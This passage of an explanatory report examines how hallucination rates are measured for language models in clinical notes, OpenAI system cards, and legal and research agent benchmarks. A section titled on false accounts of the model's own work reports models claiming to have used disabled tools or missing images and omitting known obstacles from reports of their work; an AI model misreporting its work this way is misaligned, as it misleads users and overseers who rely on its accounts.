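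To find omissions, someone has to decide which items in the source are important and then look for each one in the summary. OpenAI's HealthBench can penalize missing information in answers to health questions because doctors wrote its grading criteria in advance, but no such criteria exist for an ordinary hospital stay.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked notes written by a language model against consultation transcripts, and the transcripts against the notes. The model wrote 450 notes, one for each of 25 primary care consultations under each of 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

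The doctors labeled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They labeled a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

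| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Omissions were a little more than twice as common as hallucinations by percentage, but nine times as common per note. The two ratios differ because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, and a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note. The omission rate also counts transcript sentences that were not clinically relevant, so the notes must have lost more than 3.45% of the relevant information.

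Hallucinations were more likely to be graded major (44%) than omissions were (17%). But omissions were so much more common that notes still contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Counting only hallucinations would have missed most of the errors that could affect a patient's care.

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 concerned context and 20 concerned causes. The major ones occurred most often in the plan, the section that sets out tests, treatment and follow-up.

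### What the 1.47% describes

The 1.47% is an average over every version the researchers tried, including those they rejected, so no single version necessarily had that rate. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. The 25 notes written this way contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 450 notes. An earlier version with a structured prompt had nine. Adding the list of facts also increased major omissions from 24 to 47.

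A developer needs to count omissions and hallucinations separately, because a change to a prompt can reduce one and increase the other. Asgari and colleagues rewrote their original prompt to ask for, among other things, important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. The new prompt reduced both major and minor omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. A doctor would probably prefer the new prompt, even though it was worse on hallucinations alone.

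The rewritten prompt also produced one major hallucination, compared with four for the structured prompt. Asgari and colleagues describe this as a 75% reduction, but with only 25 notes for each prompt, a difference of three errors could easily be due to chance. The fall in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is stronger evidence of improvement.

They also report that their best versions had lower rates of major errors than those published for human note-takers. The earlier research they cite found about one error and four omissions per human-written note, but it did not assess the effect on patient safety. The comparison therefore favors the model, because it counts only the model's major errors but all of the human errors.

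*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that range could come from the choice of unit. For example, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, which is a response-level rate. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a rate per sentence, which is close to a claim-level rate. If each of their 191 hallucinations had been in a different note, 42% of their notes would also have contained one. Some notes probably had several, so the real share was lower, but the two studies' results are much closer than 1.47% and 42% make them look.

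The emergency study also graded the harm from errors on a scale from 0 to 7. The average error scored 0.57, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Omissions affected 47% of GPT-4's summaries, and 33% of the summaries had no errors of any kind. A hospital could reasonably use such drafts if doctors check them, but the low average doesn't make those three errors less dangerous for the patients affected.

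Studies still rarely grade harm. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one study analyzed the risk to patients.

### The 12% rate from a seven-hospital system

Asgari and colleagues worked with short transcripts, but a hospital record can contain years of notes, and a tool built into the record system has to choose which ones to read. In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint on one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a seven-hospital system. Epic sells the record software that many American hospitals use.

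According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog post about the preprint, the 12% is the percentage of individual claims flagged as hallucinations. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 "atomic content units", which resemble FActScore's atomic facts, and flagged 11.79% of them. The average summary had about 60 units, of which about seven were flagged, so the share of summaries with at least one hallucination was probably much higher than 12%.

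This rate comes from the detector, which is itself an agent. Physicians checked its verdicts on a validation set of only five summaries, containing 295 units, and agreed with all but nine (96.95% agreement). If the tool's error rate is near 12%, a detector that never flagged anything would still have agreed with the physicians on about 88% of units.

Those nine disagreements leave the true rate fairly uncertain. If the detector erred equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector handles unusual patients.

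Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated but does not define hallucination. The word could cover anything from an invented diagnosis to a correct detail that the detector failed to find in the notes. Yesil Science also does not grade severity, so readers cannot compare the 12% with Asgari and colleagues' count of major errors.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes for each summary. That figure is not enough to support Yesil Science's charge of cherry-picking, because hospital notes repeat one another and a small selection might contain most of what matters. But the tool could have missed a drug allergy in one of the notes it didn't use, and a hallucination rate would not reflect that omission.

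The summaries were also unstable. When the researchers generated 385 of them a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who regenerates a summary may therefore get different errors, and approving one version does not guarantee that the next is accurate.

### Errors that doctors notice while using a tool

A hospital could instead ask doctors how often a tool they use is wrong, or measure how much they edit its drafts. The amount of editing is a doubtful measure of accuracy. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* that a tool's summaries needed less editing than physicians' own but contained more confabulations (invented information).

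Stanford's hospital asked physicians directly for feedback on MedAgentBrief, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that drafts discharge summaries. TechTarget reports that it drafted summaries every night for ten weeks for 11 physicians, who could use or ignore them. In feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. They generally rated the risk of harm as low, and one rating of moderate harm went to further review.

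The 2% figure is low partly because inaccuracies have their own category. If any false statement counts as a hallucination, between 20% and 22% of the summaries contained one, depending on how many fell into both categories. The physicians knew their patients, which helped them spot a wrong drug or date, but busy doctors may not look up a plausible detail from before the patient came under their care. They could report only the errors they noticed, like the judges whose decisions are in Charlotin's database.

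## Company tests on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts: OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has built a test from some of the ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for false statements. It has also tested models on ordinary ChatGPT prompts and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI can use conversations that no university or hospital has, but outsiders cannot see them or repeat the grading.

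### Ordinary ChatGPT prompts: GPT-5

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, as they can by default in ChatGPT. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. The claim-level rate is the share of claims with an error of either kind. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error.

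The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart, and the last two follow from them.

| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 48% |
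| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 66% |

If 95.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were correct and its average answer had 7.2 correct claims, the average answer had about 7.5 claims in all. If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of answers would contain an error (1 − 0.955^7.5). The reported figure is 4.8%, about a sixth of that.

The two figures differ partly because the 4.8% leaves out answers whose only errors are minor. Errors may also cluster in a few answers, but that can't explain much of the gap. At these rates, 100 answers contain about 34 wrong claims. If five answers held all of them, each would have about seven, which is nearly the total number of claims in an average answer. Most of the wrong claims are therefore probably minor errors in other answers.

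If major errors are independent too, about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims was major, compared with more than one in five of o3's. That would help explain why answers with a major error fell by 78% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, while wrong claims fell by only 65%. But the card's section on hallucinations does not define a major error. A wrong filing deadline would surely count, but a wrong year for a court decision might not.

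To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. OpenAI took this as a reason to trust the grader.

Wei and colleagues made a similar argument for SAFE, but they reported how many disagreements they examined and how many SAFE got right. OpenAI gives neither number and does not state the raters' qualifications. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is also large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The raters judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so they could not catch errors in statements the grader skipped.

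The same card shows how much a model's error rate depends on the prompts. Without web access, o3 answered 46% of SimpleQA's short questions wrong and gpt-5-thinking 40%, a relative fall of 13%. On the LongFact and FActScore prompts, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was about 1% with browsing, and it made over 80% fewer errors than o3.

### Three sets of harder prompts: GPT-5.5 Instant

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes hallucination tests on three sets of prompts:

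- The factuality-heavy set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
- The user-flagged set contains de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models reported factual errors.
- The high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, for which correct answers are especially important.

A grading model with web access again checked the answers. The response-level rate now counts answers with any factual error, not just major ones, so it is not comparable with GPT-5's 4.8%.

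OpenAI explains that it made the tests difficult to get a sensitive signal of progress, and warns that the results do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors in production, meaning in everyday use by the public. The statistical case for hard prompts is good. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved an error rate of 1%, a tester needs roughly 4,700 claims from each model. If the starting rate is 20%, about 200 claims are enough. (Both figures assume independent errors and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.)

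A drawback of testing on hard prompts is that the error rate can be far from the rate in production. Suppose 5% of ChatGPT prompts are hard and 20% of the claims in the answers to them are wrong, while only 1% of the claims are wrong in answers to the other 95%. If every answer contains the same number of claims, the overall error rate is 1.95%, about a tenth of the rate on the hard prompts.

GPT-5's 4.5% production rate is an average over everything people ask ChatGPT, including recipes and homework, so it wouldn't help a lawyer much either. A lawyer needs the rate on legal questions that come up in practice, which are probably harder than the average ChatGPT prompt and easier than the prompts OpenAI picked for their difficulty.

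### What a 52.5% fall leaves open

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations. The system card charts the actual rates, but the announcement gives only the relative reductions, and a 52.5% reduction is possible from any starting rate. The starting rates in this table are hypothetical.

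| Wrong claims before | Wrong claims after | Ten-claim answers with an error, before | Ten-claim answers with an error, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95% | 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 89% | 63% |
| 40% | 19% | 99% | 88% |

In the first row, the new model makes about one fewer error per 100 claims, and in the last row 21 fewer. But the last model is still useless for unsupervised legal or medical work, because nearly nine in ten of its answers contain an error. The share of bad answers halves only when errors are rare to begin with. (The calculation assumes independent errors, as before.)

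The 52.5% also combines medicine, finance and law, so a law firm can't tell from it how much errors fell in law. If the three fields had contributed equal numbers of errors, falls of 80%, 60% and 17.5% would produce the same total, and any of the three could be the figure for law.

"Fewer hallucinated claims" could mean a lower count or a lower rate, which differ if the new model's answers are shorter or longer. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter, which could reduce the count without making the model more accurate. But its answers were 11% to 21% longer than its predecessor's, based on the lengths OpenAI reports for two health tests, so shorter answers probably don't explain the improvement, at least in medicine. If the 52.5% is a fall in the rate, and longer answers contain proportionally more claims, a typical medical answer would have 42% to 47% fewer false claims.

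### Conversations that users flagged: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a much shorter section on hallucinations. It covers only conversations in which users had flagged an error, and measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI had already used both measures for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so people who already use higher settings should expect a smaller gain.

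The second measure is probably easier to grade, because the grader looks for a specific error instead of checking every claim. It also covers errors that bothered someone. But users, like the physicians at Stanford's hospital, can report only the errors they notice. They can also flag a true statement by mistake, and the card's section on the test doesn't describe any step to confirm that flagged statements were false.

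OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall.

Choosing conversations in which an earlier model failed can also exaggerate a new model's advantage. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, only ten questions are on both lists, and each model would give the same answers if retested. On a test of the 100 questions the first model got wrong, the first model fails all of them and the second fails ten. The second appears to make 90% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

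OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in production. Testing on these conversations can also distort the comparison between models. The size of this distortion in Astra's results is unclear because the section omits the names of the earlier models that made the flagged errors. If all of them were older than Sol, the selection may have favored Astra and Sol about equally. OpenAI also does not say there whether it kept these conversations out of Astra's training.

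In another part of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI came closer to measuring how often misbehavior occurs in production. It took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced GPT-5.5's replies with new ones from GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a judge to look for several kinds of misbehavior, including fabricated facts. When OpenAI tested this method by simulating GPT-5.5, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 30 per 100,000 into an estimate of 20 or 45.

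The forecast for Sol apparently included a rise in fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider the increases especially risky, because the overall rate was very low and the judge for this category was known to have lower precision. Because fabrication was so rare, false alarms could make up much of the count. The judge also relied on the model's written reasoning, so it would probably have missed unintentional errors.

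OpenAI has kept using the single test on flagged conversations. It is the only test listed under "Hallucinations" in the contents of both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out in October.

### A published rate that changed twice in about a day

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from September 3 and found that these figures had briefly changed. Early copies gave the same rates, a copy from 5:20 that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, and the original figures were back by the next evening. The change temporarily raised the relative reduction from Sol to Astra from 66% to 79%.

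An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That matters little for a score of 90%, but it can double or halve an error rate of 4%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are not unusual and that companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

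Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card gives very few details of the benchmark and omits the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the difference between 2% and 4.2%. If the test had 500 independent items, the 95% confidence interval around 4.2% would be about 2.4% to 6.0%. With 5,000 items it would be about 3.6% to 4.8%, and chance would be unlikely to explain a result of 2%.

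The benchmark may measure how often a model misrepresents its own abilities, rather than how often it gets facts about the world wrong. OpenAI lists it in a table of alignment results, beside tests of whether the model evades rules. The same page describes a "capability hallucination" test, in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The benchmark's two rates, 12.2% and 4.2%, differ by a similar factor of 2.9. OpenAI does not say that these are the same test, but the ratios are close enough that 4.2% can't be safely quoted as Astra's rate of factual errors.

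### What outsiders can check

The table compares the cards' sections on hallucinations. The GPT-5 column covers only the test on production prompts.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Representative of ChatGPT use | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged, high-stakes | User-flagged |
| Claim-level rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers counted as bad | At least one major error | At least one error | Any error, or the flagged error |
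| Grader | Model with web access | Model with web access | Not described |
| Comparison with people | 75% agreement | Not described | Not described |

OpenAI has good reasons to keep the prompts private. Even de-identified conversations about illnesses and lawsuits can reveal who wrote them, and other developers could train their models on published test questions. The Stanford team withheld half of its legal questions for a similar reason.

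OpenAI could still protect privacy while publishing the number of prompts, the grading instructions and a table comparing the grader's verdicts with people's. For its test on LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI used public prompts and printed the exact grading instructions in an appendix, so another laboratory could run much the same test. Nobody outside the company can do that with the high-stakes set, which is the most relevant to doctors and lawyers.

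### False accounts of the model's own work

OpenAI classifies some false statements as deception rather than hallucination. In one test for GPT-5, OpenAI disabled the model's browsing tools or made them return error codes. It judged 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. In another test, it removed the images from questions that depended on them, and the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3. For Astra, OpenAI used tasks that would normally need a search tool but made the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

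Many of these responses would also be hallucinations under a definition that includes unsupported statements. If a legal agent can't reach its database and answers from memory without disclosing this, the lawyer will assume each claim comes from a source.

This problem has grown in one respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists seven safety highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. One is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. None of the seven concerns factual errors about the world.

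### Why a HealthBench score is not a hallucination rate

OpenAI also publishes results on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against doctors' criteria, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' uses. The scores measure the quality of the answers, and factual accuracy is only part of that.

Suppose the 84-year-old patient on a reduced dose of apixaban asks how to take it safely. In this hypothetical rubric, an answer's score is its points divided by the ten available.

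| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 2.5 mg twice a day | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against stopping without asking a doctor | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calls aspirin safe to add for pain | −5 | No | Yes | No |
| Score | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Answer A is incomplete but entirely true. Answer B has the same score but contains dangerous advice, because aspirin raises the risk of bleeding. Suppose answer C also states, wrongly, that apixaban leaves the body within an hour. No criterion covers this claim, so answer C would still get full marks. Subtracting a HealthBench score from 100% therefore doesn't give an error rate.

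Rubrics penalize omissions but also reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity, and now adjusts scores for it. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score falls from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score was 60.5.

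OpenAI revised Astra's published HealthBench results on September 22 because it had misconfigured the original runs. The launch page still lists 63.4% for HealthBench Professional.

HealthBench Professional allows a comparison between companies. On the launch page, OpenAI lists 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 56.4% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's lead of 2.5 points over Fable 5 could come from fewer false statements, fewer omissions or both. The page gives no Claude scores for the internal hallucination benchmark. AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers from both companies' models on the same questions, but tests them without search tools.

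## Errors in an agent's intermediate steps: LexAgentHallu and tests of research agents

OpenAI's hallucination tests grade the answer that the user reads. An agent does much of its work before it responds, through searches, notes and provisional conclusions, and mistakes in these steps don't always show in the answer.

Suppose that in January 2026 a lender asks a Chinese legal agent whether it is too late to sue over a written loan that was due in March 2023. China's Civil Code gives the lender three years, so there is still time. The agent works as follows:

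1. It looks up the time limit, and its tool returns the correct article, which gives three years.
2. It misreads the article and notes a limit of two years.
3. It recalls that Article 1300 of the Civil Code adds a year for written loans. The Code has only 1,260 articles.
4. It adds the two periods and tells the lender that the deadline is in March 2026.

The answer is right because the two errors cancel out. The same agent would tell a lender with an oral loan that the deadline passed in March 2025, and that lender might give up a valid claim. To find such errors, evaluators have to read the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

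### Legal errors and process errors

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The questions come from existing legal benchmarks and from the last three years of China's national judicial exam. Slightly more than half have a fixed answer, and the rest require a written analysis.

The researchers worked with licensed lawyers to define 27 types of error in two layers. The legal layer covers mistakes about the law, and the process layer covers mistakes in how the agent does its work.

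| Layer | Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Authority | 4 | Citing a statute that does not exist |
| Legal | Doctrine | 6 | Omitting an exception that decides the case |
| Legal | Court procedure | 5 | Giving the wrong deadline |
| Legal | Application to the facts | 4 | Mixing up the parties |
| Process | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Contradicting an earlier step |
| Process | Memory | 1 | Forgetting what the user asked |
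| Process | Tools | 2 | Misreading what a tool returned |

Zhou and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, using the word for much more than false or unsupported statements. Their judge also flags an agent for running the same search twice or skipping a step in its analysis, which can waste time without making any statement false.

The labels come from a procedure with four steps:

1. Legal experts check the reference answer to each question, or write one if none exists.
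2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the question and answer into a checklist. For each of the 19 legal types, it notes whether the type applies and what the agent has to get right, such as which article to cite. Experts then review every item.
3. A judge model reads the whole trajectory under seven separate prompts, one for each group of errors, so that it looks for only a few related errors at a time.
4. For each type, the judge gives a yes or no, quotes the passage and names the step where the error began.

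One mistake can count several times. The agent's misreading of the time limit counts as a misdescribed statute, a wrong deadline and a misread tool result. A different prompt covers each of these errors, so the judge could flag all three.

### Frequency and density

Zhou and colleagues report two main measures. For each trajectory, let *F* be the number of error types that the judge flags and *A* the number that apply to the question.

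- Hallucination frequency = (trajectories with *F* of at least 1) / (all trajectories)
- Hallucination density = the average of *F* / *A* over all trajectories

They calculate frequency overall and for each layer, and density for each layer separately. If ten legal types and seven process types apply to the loan question, the agent's trajectory scores as follows:

| | Types flagged | Types that apply | Frequency | Density |
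|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3 (non-existent source, misdescribed source, wrong deadline) | 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Process | 1 (misread tool result) | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |

The overall frequency is also 1, and it would still be 1 if the agent had made only one of these errors. Density reflects the number of error types, but it is not a claim-level rate. An agent that invented ten statutes would have the same density as an agent that invented one, because both make a single type of error.

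### Errors in nine of ten trajectories

The researchers tested 18 setups. Fifteen pair each of five general models with each of three ways of organizing an agent's work. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In Plan-and-Execute, it writes a plan first. LawThinker adds a step in which the model checks what it has found. The other three are small models from the LRAS family, trained specifically for legal search.

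This table shows five of the 18, including the best and the worst by overall frequency:

| | Any error | Legal error | Process error | Legal density | Process density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% | 0.279 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% | 0.279 | 0.172 |
| LRAS, 14 billion parameters | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% | 0.311 | 0.231 |
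| Qwen3.5-9B, LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 0.355 | 0.470 |

Nearly every trajectory contains at least one error, so the overall frequency of errors barely differs between setups. The frequency of process errors varies far more. GPT-5.4 made fewer process errors with LawThinker's extra phase, but the small Qwen model did worse with it than with ReAct.

Frequency is also very sensitive to false alarms, because one is enough to mark a trajectory as bad. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the error types that an agent did not commit. A flawless trajectory with 20 applicable types would have a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95^20). The same false alarms would add at most 0.05 to the density. The legal densities of 0.26 to 0.36 are therefore better evidence than the frequencies near 90% that these agents make many mistakes.

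Three qualified lawyers checked 1,395 of the judge's decisions. They agreed with the judge on 86.9% and with one another on 95.1%, so the judge was less reliable than another lawyer would have been. Zhou and colleagues don't report false alarms and missed errors separately, so readers can't calculate how far off the frequencies are. They also don't name the judge model. Agreement between the model and the lawyers was higher for the checklists, at 94.2% in a similar check of 2,391 items.

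Certain errors tend to occur together. A trajectory with a wrong deadline was 2.8 times as likely as the average trajectory to give the wrong route of appeal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such errors share a cause. This is plausible, since an agent working from the wrong procedure will get several details wrong. But the judge assesses deadlines and appeals under the same prompt, so finding one error might also make it more likely to flag the other.

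### Right answers with errors behind them

For questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often a trajectory with the right answer contained an error. On average, 68% of these trajectories had at least one legal error and 37% had at least one process error. Across systems, the share with legal errors ranged from 61% to 78%, and the share with process errors ranged from 7% to 85%. The process-error share was 8% for GPT-5.4 with ReAct and at most 10% for the LRAS models.

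The researchers call this the "Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason" rate, but it also includes trajectories in which the answer doesn't depend on the errors. In the loan example, the answer does depend on them. But an agent could also pick the right option for a sound reason and misstate a rule about another option, or make a mistake in the second step and correct it in the fifth. Both trajectories count if the judge flags the mistake. The 68% is therefore an upper estimate of how often agents reach the right answer by relying on incorrect law.

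The figure still matters to a lawyer. Even if an agent answers 80% of exam questions correctly, a lawyer can infer little about whether its explanations are safe to copy into a brief.

### How the choice of questions raises the rates

Before the experts saw the questions with fixed answers, six models tried each question four times. Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if all 24 attempts failed. Like the results on OpenAI's high-stakes prompts, these results are therefore not error rates for ordinary questions.

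The filter particularly affects right answers with errors behind them, because it changes how many right answers come from luck. For example, an agent might answer 100 four-option questions and guess whenever it doesn't know.

| | Ordinary questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80 | 20 |
| Guesses correctly | 5 | 20 |
| Right answers that are guesses | 6% | 50% |

A lucky guess usually comes with a faulty explanation, so the same agent would have a much higher rate of right answers with wrong reasoning on the filtered questions, even though it reasons the same way.

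This kind of filtering also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong, because models that answer them correctly are marked as failing. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions are faulty in this way. If all 24 attempts fail on 5% of the sound questions and 60% of the faulty ones, the filter keeps 490 sound questions and 120 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 2% to about 20%. The experts' review should have caught many of these questions, but two people did all the annotation in about 170 to 250 hours, or about three to four and a half minutes per question.

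Selecting hard questions can't fully explain the error rates, because legal errors were most frequent in open tasks, which Zhou and colleagues did not filter by difficulty. They kept all the questions from one benchmark of practical legal work and chose others by the quality of the reference text. The rate of legal errors was nearly 100% for analyzing a case or drafting a court's reasoning, compared with about 82% for questions of legal knowledge. Long answers have more room for error, as they did in the tests of Lexis and Westlaw.

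The questions and error types are based on Chinese law, which relies mainly on statutes. The researchers point out that the types omit errors typical of common-law systems, such as treating a merely persuasive decision as binding. An American version of the test would need new error types as well as new questions.

### MIRAGE-Bench: one risky moment at a time

Whole trajectories are hard to compare because two agents with the same task soon end up in different situations. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this by stopping the task at a moment when agents tend to go wrong. They save everything the agent has seen so far, give the same snapshot to each model, and judge only the model's next action.

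In one snapshot, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. It has finished with Mike Chen and clicked to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat is still open. An agent that assumes the click worked will send Mark's message to Mike. In another, a colleague asks the agent a question it doesn't have the information to answer, and it replies "1-2 weeks".

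The researchers took these moments from six existing tests of agents in simulated offices, websites and software projects. They ran agents on the tasks, picked out the risky steps by hand and had OpenAI's o4-mini write variations. They kept only steps where the agent had enough information to act correctly, which separates hallucinations from mistakes due to missing knowledge.

A judge, also o4-mini, gives each action one of three grades:

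- Faithful: the agent recognizes the problem, for example by noting that the wrong chat is open.
- Incomplete: it neither recognizes the problem nor invents anything, for example by continuing to look for a button that isn't there.
- Hallucinated: it acts on something false or made up.

The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots with the lowest grade. Among models that completed the test, it ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is of little use now. The differences between situations are more informative. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of snapshots with an impossible goal, 32.3% of those with an unanswerable question, and none of those with a distracting pop-up. Its overall rate of 33.9% depends on how many snapshots of each kind the test contains.

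The rate also covers only risky moments, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often these occur in normal use. Because the test ends after one action, it can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake a step later.

The judge, o4-mini, matched human labels on 75.6% of a sample of 160 snapshots. It caught 78.9% of the actions that humans had labeled as hallucinated, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 89.5%. When the researchers reran o4-mini with some randomness in its output, it repeated its original verdict only 82% to 85% of the time. With errors this large, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

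### DeepTRACE: do the sources support the report?

Deep research agents search the web, read what they find and write a long report with citations. Lawyers, doctors and analysts could start their own work from such a report, and few would open every source.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search and research products on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 concern public controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. DeepTRACE examines the finished report and not the steps behind it, but it does so in detail:

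1. A language model splits the report into statements and marks which are relevant to the question.
2. Software downloads the text of each source.
3. A table records which statements cite which sources.
4. A judge compares every statement with every source and fills in a second table that shows which sources support which statements.

Comparing the tables gives two rates. The unsupported rate is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In the researchers' example, one of six relevant statements has no support (17%), and four of seven citations are accurate (57%).

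| | Sources per report | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5's research mode was far ahead, though about one in five of its citations still led to a source that did not support the statement. (The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, which conflicts with its table.)

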